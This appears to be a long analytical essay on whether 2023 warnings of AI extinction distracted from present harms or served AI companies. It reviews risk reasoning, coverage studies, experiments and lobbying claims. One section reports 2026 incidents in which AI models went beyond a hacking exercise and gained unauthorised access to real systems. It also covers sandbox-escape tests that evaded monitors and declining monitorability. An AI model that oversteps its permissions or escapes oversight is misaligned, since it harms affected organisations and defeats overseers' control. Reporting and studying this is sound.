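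They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. That August, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Both points could be true even if attention is limited. Price (2023) accepted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a later version of the reply, that limited time and money force choices, but thought this was a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together.

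Price and Connelly's central argument is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, a rule they take from safety engineering. They borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, how much evidence people should demand depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

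Price and Connelly cite the Space Shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. It exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the booster rocket supplier had argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that AI should be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

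Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed the future machine that AI researchers fear. Institutions were also responsible for judging the engineers' advice, and AI had no such institutions. Price and Connelly think this gave an influential journal more responsibility, because its editors were doing part of such an institution's job.

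Price and Connelly's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, because nobody in 2023 could have shown that the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 1 in 10 million, or anywhere near that low. The argument is weaker against *Nature*'s worry about competition between nations. Price and Connelly treat a false alarm as the less harmful mistake, as it is in an emergency room. That comparison no longer holds if doomsday talk pushes countries into an arms race, because a false alarm could then also end in catastrophe.

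### An example with invented numbers

An expected-value calculation can compare an unlikely disaster with a certain harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faulty AI systems in hospitals and benefit offices are certain to cause 100,000 deaths over the next decade, and that a future AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people.

- Faulty systems: 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 expected deaths
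- Future AI: 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

The unlikely disaster has eight times the expected loss, and its expected loss would remain larger until its probability fell below 1 in 80,000. So a person can think extinction is very unlikely and still have good reason to care about it.

To decide where to spend its money, a government also needs to know how much good the money would do. Suppose one programme would prevent half of the deaths from faulty systems, saving 50,000 lives. Another, at the same price, would reduce the chance of extinction by a twentieth, saving 40,000 expected lives. On these figures the government should fund the first programme, although it addresses the smaller expected loss. Price and Connelly's rule explains why *Nature* should not have dismissed extinction, but it cannot show that extinction should come first.

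A familiar objection is that sums like these let any imagined catastrophe outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a vast number of people. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. He replies that he will kill a trillion trillion people, so the expected loss is now a trillion lives, and by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. His threat is finite, unlike the infinite punishment in Pascal's wager, but however low a probability you give it, he can name a number large enough to make up for it.

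Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise an alarm, which the mugger lacks, and that the probabilities AI researchers were giving were "very far from tiny". Another reply is to count only people alive today. The loss then cannot exceed 8 billion lives, so a one-in-a-trillion threat has an expected loss of less than a hundredth of one life. A person can fear extinction from AI without counting the enormous future populations that some longtermists include in their sums, but the mugger's argument depends on them.

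All this depends heavily on the probability. Price concedes that such estimates are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgement, but he thinks decision-makers have nothing better when doing nothing is also a choice. Jecker and colleagues asked what the odds were, since there are no statistics on past AI catastrophes to consult. The claim that the danger is speculative is most persuasive here, because if the experts' estimates are guesses, multiplying them by 8 billion makes them look more precise without making them better.

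### How speculative the literature is

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academics support such claims. In September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals, for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 results and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and work that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

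Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining how that would happen. Many also calculated dates or probabilities. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another estimated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give an unjustified impression of objectivity. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and diminishing returns to research make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely.

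Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise. The criticism of false precision and the complaint about consciousness are fair, but a weak argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge some of the review's limits: the two databases do not cover all scientific views, and much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. The search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so the search would have missed an experiment on whether a model evades its monitor unless the paper used such language. The search dates from September 2024, so the review could not cover what AI systems did in the next two years.

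### Evidence from actual systems

In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Staff had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

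Anthropic had found four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, but these are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that attacked a real company under those conditions may have believed what it was told. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to do the same.

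The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reported in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that, after a series of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. This was far less than the six-month halt the pause letter had asked of every laboratory.

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions to be low as of July 2026. The year before, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The independent evaluation group METR reviewed the newer assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause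 a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief. Anthropic had the right to veto it but did not remove anything.

If people are safe because models have limited abilities, that protection weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

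Developers' ability to monitor their models was also declining. They often use one AI system to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in December that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor has less to read when a model can solve problems without writing down its steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

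The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its test runs, even though its safeguards were off. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps. Because the researchers had asked for the escapes, the results show the models' ability to escape, not their inclination to do so. The institute had no figures on how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

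It is no longer reasonable to call loss of control purely hypothetical. There is now good evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that affect real people, and that the methods for catching them are getting weaker. Nobody could point to such evidence in 2023, when Noel Sharkey said there was no evidence of an existential threat. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that systems will behave as intended.

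To cause extinction, a system would have to be capable of defeating humanity's efforts to stop it, and would have to keep acting in ways that led there. Going too far in a hacking exercise does not show either. Richards and colleagues had argued in their Noema essay that people would get several chances to notice a growing danger and intervene. The 2026 evidence partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training and the British institute paused its riskiest tests when something went wrong, but the monitoring results suggest that people may notice less in future.

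The evidence has not produced a trustworthy probability either. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an earlier incident, takes the danger seriously but wrote that the science of loss-of-control risk is, "to put it generously, nascent". She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests without making them safer. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Bareis and colleagues largely agree with her on this, but they conclude that attention should move to the present, while she concludes that researchers should publish far more evidence.

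A government can require companies to contain their tests, report incidents and let outsiders examine the results without first determining how likely extinction is. The incidents of 2026 are sufficient grounds for these requirements. Because they affected people and organisations, they are also among the present harms that *Nature*'s editors wanted to discuss.

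## Whether extinction talk drew attention from present harms

Even if the danger of extinction is real, talking about it could have cost attention, money or laws that would have helped people AI was already harming. The critics of 2023 mostly asserted this without figures, and many of the people who answered them did the same. The attention claim has three premises:

1. Extinction talk gained attention in 2023.
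2. Attention, money and lawmaking time are limited.
3. Extinction talk gained at the expense of present harms.

Few people dispute that extinction got more attention. Most of the disagreement is about whether present harms got less attention than they otherwise would have, which is much harder to measure.

### How much coverage extinction got

Journalists wrote about AI with more alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the release and found that the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were, so these figures cannot show how much of the alarm was about extinction rather than, say, fraud.

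Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted extinction risks separately from other harms in news coverage. They collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms each article mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned at least one harm, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned legal and rights-related risks. Privacy and discrimination each came up in about 13 percent, and extinction, loss of control or similar dangers in only 7.2 percent.

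On these figures, extinction was a small part of what people read about AI's dangers. It still got about four times as much coverage as AI's environmental harms, which came up in only 1.9 percent of the articles, so the distraction argument is stronger for energy and water use than for bias.

The count has serious limits. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from reading about three quarters of the articles they had selected. GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human coders, and the researchers left out the categories it handled worst, including concentrated power, which the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had put among the most pressing harms. A passing mention of extinction counted as much as a front-page story about it. The biggest problem for testing the attention claim is that the percentages cover the whole period at once. They cannot show whether coverage of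 discrimination fell in the months when coverage of extinction rose.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. It classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term risks (defined as hypothetical or existential), and 32 as not mainly about risk. Articles on both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those on short-term risks increased more. None of the politicians, NGO representatives or academic computer scientists in the sample wrote an article on long-term risk.

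One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in *Göteborgs-Posten* whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". It came out in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. Her colleagues coded that article for the study. With so few articles from one country, the Swedish results are only suggestive, but extinction does not seem to have pushed everything else out of the debate.

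### Share, number and what would have happened anyway

People who argue about coverage often use different measures without noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's newspapers published these stories about AI in the month before an extinction warning and in a month some time after it:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 400 (40%) | 900 (30%) |
| Extinction | 50 (5%) | 450 (15%) |
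| Everything else about AI | 550 (55%) | 1,650 (55%) |
| All AI stories | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The share of coverage about present harms fell by ten percentage points, exactly what extinction gained, but the number of newspaper stories about those harms more than doubled. Critics of the warning could cite the fall in share, and its defenders could cite the rise in stories. The share matters most where space is fixed, as at a summit with four sessions, but someone who has lost a job because of a faulty program and needs a journalist to investigate has more reason to care about the number of stories.

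Neither measure isolates the warning's effect, because ChatGPT was also increasing coverage. Suppose that 40 percent of AI stories would have been about present harms without the warning. If newspapers would have published 2,500 AI stories, 1,000 would have been about present harms, and the warning would have reduced that number by 100, even though the number of such stories rose. If they would have published only 2,000, 800 would have been about present harms, and the warning would have added 100. Nobody can observe the month without the warning, so every study of the attention claim has to estimate what coverage would have been.

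Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks that attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics, and that only evidence can settle which. If the two fields compete for a fixed amount of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But attention to AI safety might also persuade people that the consequences of AI matter, which would increase the total, and some of the increase could go to AI ethics. Häggström, a mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side, had expected to find each field accusing the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

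### Limited attention and limited worry

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether one threat displaces another. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others, and the "finite pool of attention" hypothesis is the same claim about attention. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, and that the evidence for a finite pool of worry was limited.

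This supports the premise that attention is limited, but it also shows that people can stop talking about a threat without deciding that it matters less. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, whereas extinction and biased software are both about AI. An article on one AI topic can easily lead to the other, so attention is more likely to spread between them than it was between the pandemic and climate change in 2020.

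### What people thought after reading about extinction

The best test of whether extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

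In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took the headlines and text from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

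Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Three of the measures are relevant to distraction: whether AI is capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The February experiment measured only capability. The researchers decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and about all three in June.

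The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, some of which could look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
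| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they made people slightly more convinced that AI could cause such harms. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought immediate harms were more likely. They expected both to have about equally large impacts.

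Only one result favours the critics. In May, after reading about extinction, people's ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened fell by 0.42 points. The adjusted probability of such a result arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi did not find the effect again in June with a larger sample, which is a good reason to doubt it. But half the people in the May experiment were British and nobody in the June one was, so the effect has not been retested in British people.

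The design of the experiments also limits what they can show. They measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a government has to divide a limited budget among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank dangers in the first two experiments, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. The experiments also did not reproduce the way critics thought the harm came about, with stories about extinction taking the place of stories about bias.

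Hoes was unsympathetic to the extinction warnings. She announced the result by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at that phrase but welcomes the finding. (In economics, tea and coffee are substitutes because people who buy more of one buy less of the other, while complements, such as printers and ink, sell together.) In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

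Other evidence about individuals supports the same conclusion. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, tested several messages about AI on 1,063 people. In its *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to have captured the public's concern, although it may have worked better on ministers.

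### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, had already examined five kinds of evidence in late 2023 on whether extinction warnings drew attention from present harms. He considered each kind weak on its own. He complained that people on both sides were making confident claims about an empirical question without checking them, and he disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction.

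Grunewald began with policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which it might have ignored if extinction talk had crowded out present harms. Members of Congress from both parties had also introduced bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill is easy, and Grunewald himself remarked that Congress was busy without legislating. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI summit were related to extinction, which supported the other side. He gave this less weight because an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers.

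Next he looked at Google searches. Interest in extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023 and then fell back, while interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" was higher afterwards than before. To separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI, he built a simple statistical model in which interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and ethics topics. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much a series normally varies.

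In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald named copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but said that most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell by 0.1, with a 95 percent interval of −0.24 to −0.02, which is a little evidence for the critics' view. He admitted that the model was not accurate, since other things probably influence both kinds of search.

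Advocates for AI ethics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all had sudden increases around the time of the warnings or soon after. These increases are weaker evidence of interest in present harms than they seem, because journalists were quoting all three as opponents of the extinction warnings. That coverage may have won them followers without drawing more attention to the harms they wanted to discuss.

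The funding figures are more persuasive, because the Ford Foundation increased its yearly funding for two groups that work on present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timeline.

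Grunewald cautioned that foundations can take months to arrange a grant, so money that arrived in August might reflect decisions made before the extinction warnings. His figures make an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but a slower decline could have come later. He also counted only grants to groups working on present harms. If funding for work on extinction grew faster, those groups could have received more money but a smaller share of the total.

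Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. He was not convinced by people who say the complaint about AI must be unfounded because nobody accuses those who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. Air pollution contributes to about 10 percent of deaths worldwide and comes partly from the same emissions as climate change, so perhaps more people should have complained that climate warnings were a distraction. Rich countries have reduced air pollution while worrying about the climate, but they might have done so faster without that worry. He concluded that each case depends on its details, which means environmentalism tells us little about AI.

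He thought the evidence as a whole gave "some reason" to believe that extinction talk had not so far reduced attention or resources for present harms. By the end he no longer thought the question very important. He argued that if people agreed about how large the risks were, they would also agree about whether one was a distraction from another. This is probably too optimistic, because two officials could agree on the size of every risk and still disagree about which risks a new law would reduce.

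### Why steady public concern does not settle the matter

A government's priorities can change without anyone's opinions changing. A ministry might have 12 officials working on AI, all of them worried about discriminatory software. If the minister asks nine of them to prepare a summit on extinction, work on discrimination will slow down, even though a survey would find the officials as worried as before. The same could happen at a research funder with a fixed annual budget, or in a parliament with room for only one AI bill in a session.

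Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make this institutional version of the claim in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, including Mhairi Aitken, who had called the extinction statement a distraction technique the year before. They argue that Britain's summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI, gave too much weight to technical safety and speculative catastrophes. In their view, this left a "visibility gap" between what AI was doing to people and what governments were discussing.

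To help close the gap, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found to individuals, society or the natural world into 14 categories. The review shows convincingly that researchers had documented many harms. It also suggests that academic work on them was thriving in 2023, since the team describes it as expansive. They did not count agenda items, staff or money before and after the warnings, so their argument that governments neglected this work because of extinction talk remains an interpretation, and governments often neglect academic research for other reasons.

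Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review how people attribute human qualities to AI in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They conclude that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple version of this argument about individuals, but leave open what happened to "institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise, and regulatory attention". This seems right. Grunewald's figures on grants and bills concern institutions, but they cover only a few months and are mostly American. The European Union is a poor place to look for the effect, because its AI law was already in draft.

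A proper test would follow the same ministries and funders for several years and record how many staff and how much money they assigned to each kind of risk. It would also need a comparison, perhaps with governments that largely ignored the warnings. Without one, an increase in spending on present harms could mean either that extinction talk helped or that it held back a larger increase.

### A philosophical analysis of the argument

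Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took a different approach and rebuilt the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation.
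- It helps companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate legislation on future AI.

According to the argument, if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, since funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives were also prominent in the debate, but executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. The researchers found limited evidence that companies framed discussion around the future, and they note that Google's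 chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable".

Their main example on legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They take this as evidence that politicians were not neglecting the present. It is good evidence about what became law, but the vetoed bill had already taken up time in hearings, negotiations and lobbying before it reached Newsom's desk. If legislative attention is limited, that left less of it for other bills.

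Swoboda and colleagues' objections about causes are stronger than their conclusion. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the rise in investment, extinction talk may still have added to it. They also made the critics' argument harder to defend than it needs to be, because three of the four effects are about companies. Someone could reject all three and still believe that a summit on extinction took up time that officials would have spent on discrimination. Richards and colleagues had made that simpler argument in their Noema essay. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's review to show that present harms kept getting attention, so the two should not count as independent findings.

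They concede that even if there was no significant distraction, there could be "some", because the two kinds of risk sometimes call for different work. For example, developers can remove biased and toxic material from a model's training data. This would be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it might do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Whether the same rules could serve both

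Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argued in August 2023 that it was largely possible to reduce both present harms and extinction risk with one set of rules, because they have the same causes. If so, lawmakers' limited time would matter much less.

One cause of both present harms and possible future ones is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an American health system that used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could do far more damage. The other cause is competition without much accountability. The Dutch tax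 authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect similar pressures to lead organisations to hand important decisions to more powerful systems before anyone has made them safe.

They propose four measures:

- Governments would give the public more control over the computing power and data that AI developers use, for instance by monitoring very large training runs.
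- Independent auditors would examine AI companies, and a standards body would set safety requirements for systems before and after release.
- People would oversee critical decisions, and nobody would use AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- Companies would spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe, and governments would pay for more research outside industry.

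Audits are the best example of a measure that could address both present harms and extinction risk. They have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also reveal a system that was undermining human control. An agency with the power to inspect and punish AI companies could use that power against both. Requiring human review of critical decisions could have protected the Dutch families, and could make it harder for a future system to act alone.

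Monitoring computing power would help much less with present harms than with extinction risks. It could alert a government to a company training an unusually powerful model, but a program that scores benefit claims needs very little computing power, so monitoring would have missed the Dutch tax authority's software. Some remedies for present harms, such as letting families the tax authority has wrongly accused appeal and get their money back, would not stop a system that had escaped human control.

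Brauner and Chan admit that the work "sometimes differs", and it differs even between audits. An auditor needs patients' medical and spending records to find the fault in the hospital software. Testing whether a new model can evade its monitor requires access to the model before its release and staff who know how to design such tests. A parliament could require both audits in one law, but the responsible agency would still have to decide which auditors to hire first.

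## Whether extinction talk served the AI companies

AI companies have an interest in which audits a law requires and who pays for them. According to the industry-interest claim, talk of extinction helped companies shape such laws and may also have brought them investors and prestige.

In 2023 critics often argued that extinction talk served the AI companies and also attacked the companies' motives. When the extinction statement came out, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute DAIR, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing when they asked the world to hold them back, but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well. Those two views are hard to reconcile, though executives who meant well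 could easily have profited from the warnings.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for industry leaders, because many people had voiced such fears only in private. Some later evidence supports him. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Their pay depends on AI's growth, so the request seems unlikely to have been a sales tactic, but their sincerity doesn't show whether the companies benefited from talk of extinction.

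### How a warning could pay

An AI company that warns of extinction is warning people about its own product, so anyone who claims that these warnings served the companies has to explain how they could be profitable. Critics have offered three explanations.

Extinction warnings may have helped AI companies attract investment. A technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and investors may expect powerful technology to make a lot of money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of salvation and threats of apocalypse together make artificial general intelligence seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

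Companies might also gain from regulation. A law about future systems could leave today's products alone, and a licence could cost more than new firms can afford. In a hypothetical case, a $20 million annual licence would take 0.2 percent of a large company's $10 billion revenue but 40 percent of a start-up's $50 million. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders wrote that the rules Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were proposing would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

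People often call this "regulatory capture", but Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define the term more strictly, as a policy that industry influenced policymakers to adopt against the public interest. Under that definition, a licence that helps OpenAI would not be capture if it also served the public, or if the companies had not influenced its adoption.

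Executives might also become the experts whom governments trust. Khlaaf and West object to this, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society's decision-makers to judge how much of it to accept.

Each explanation predicts something that an outsider could check:

| Possible gain | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
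|---|---|---|
| Investment | Companies that warn of extinction raise more than similar companies that do not | Investors cite sales and performance, and back companies that dismiss the danger |
| Favourable rules | Companies cite the danger to ask for rules, then support the bills that contain them | Companies oppose those bills |
| Standing as experts | Officials take up executives' proposals about the danger and stop listening to others | Executives get the same hearing when they talk about something else |

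### Companies that called extinction a distraction

Many people who signed the extinction statement had no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues point to the academics, politicians and philanthropists on the list. Their signatures are a good answer to the claim that the statement was a corporate plot, but a weaker one to the claim that it helped AI companies, because an executive's warning is more believable when an independent professor has signed it too.

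Some people in the industry also made the critics' argument. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said in June 2023 that debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He wanted people to worry about networks of fake accounts that could push a political message, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). Cohere also stood to gain from this view, because business customers are easier to win if they think of AI as an ordinary tool with manageable faults. The company sold AI to businesses that wanted to train models on their own data without sharing it, and Oracle had just announced that it would offer Cohere's technology to its business customers.

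That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Futurism quoted him as saying they were attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry". He also thought hypothetical dangers were diverting attention from real ones such as the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

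Meta let outsiders download its main language models, while OpenAI kept its best models private. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that LeCun worried doomsday talk would help people who wanted to ban open-source AI research. A ban would have hurt Meta far more than OpenAI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", according to Business Insider.

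Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, since the companies making them may be protecting their own interests. They cite LeCun's comments as one example. A company that wants to avoid regulation also gains more from calling the risks speculative than from warning about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how earlier industries promoted biased science to cast doubt on risks and told the media there was not enough evidence to act.

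Commercial interest cannot settle who was right about extinction. Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because of his stake in OpenAI's success has the same reason to discount LeCun's reassurance, since LeCun worked at Meta. This objection does not apply to critics such as Bender and Gebru, who were not selling AI models.

### Whether warnings brought in money

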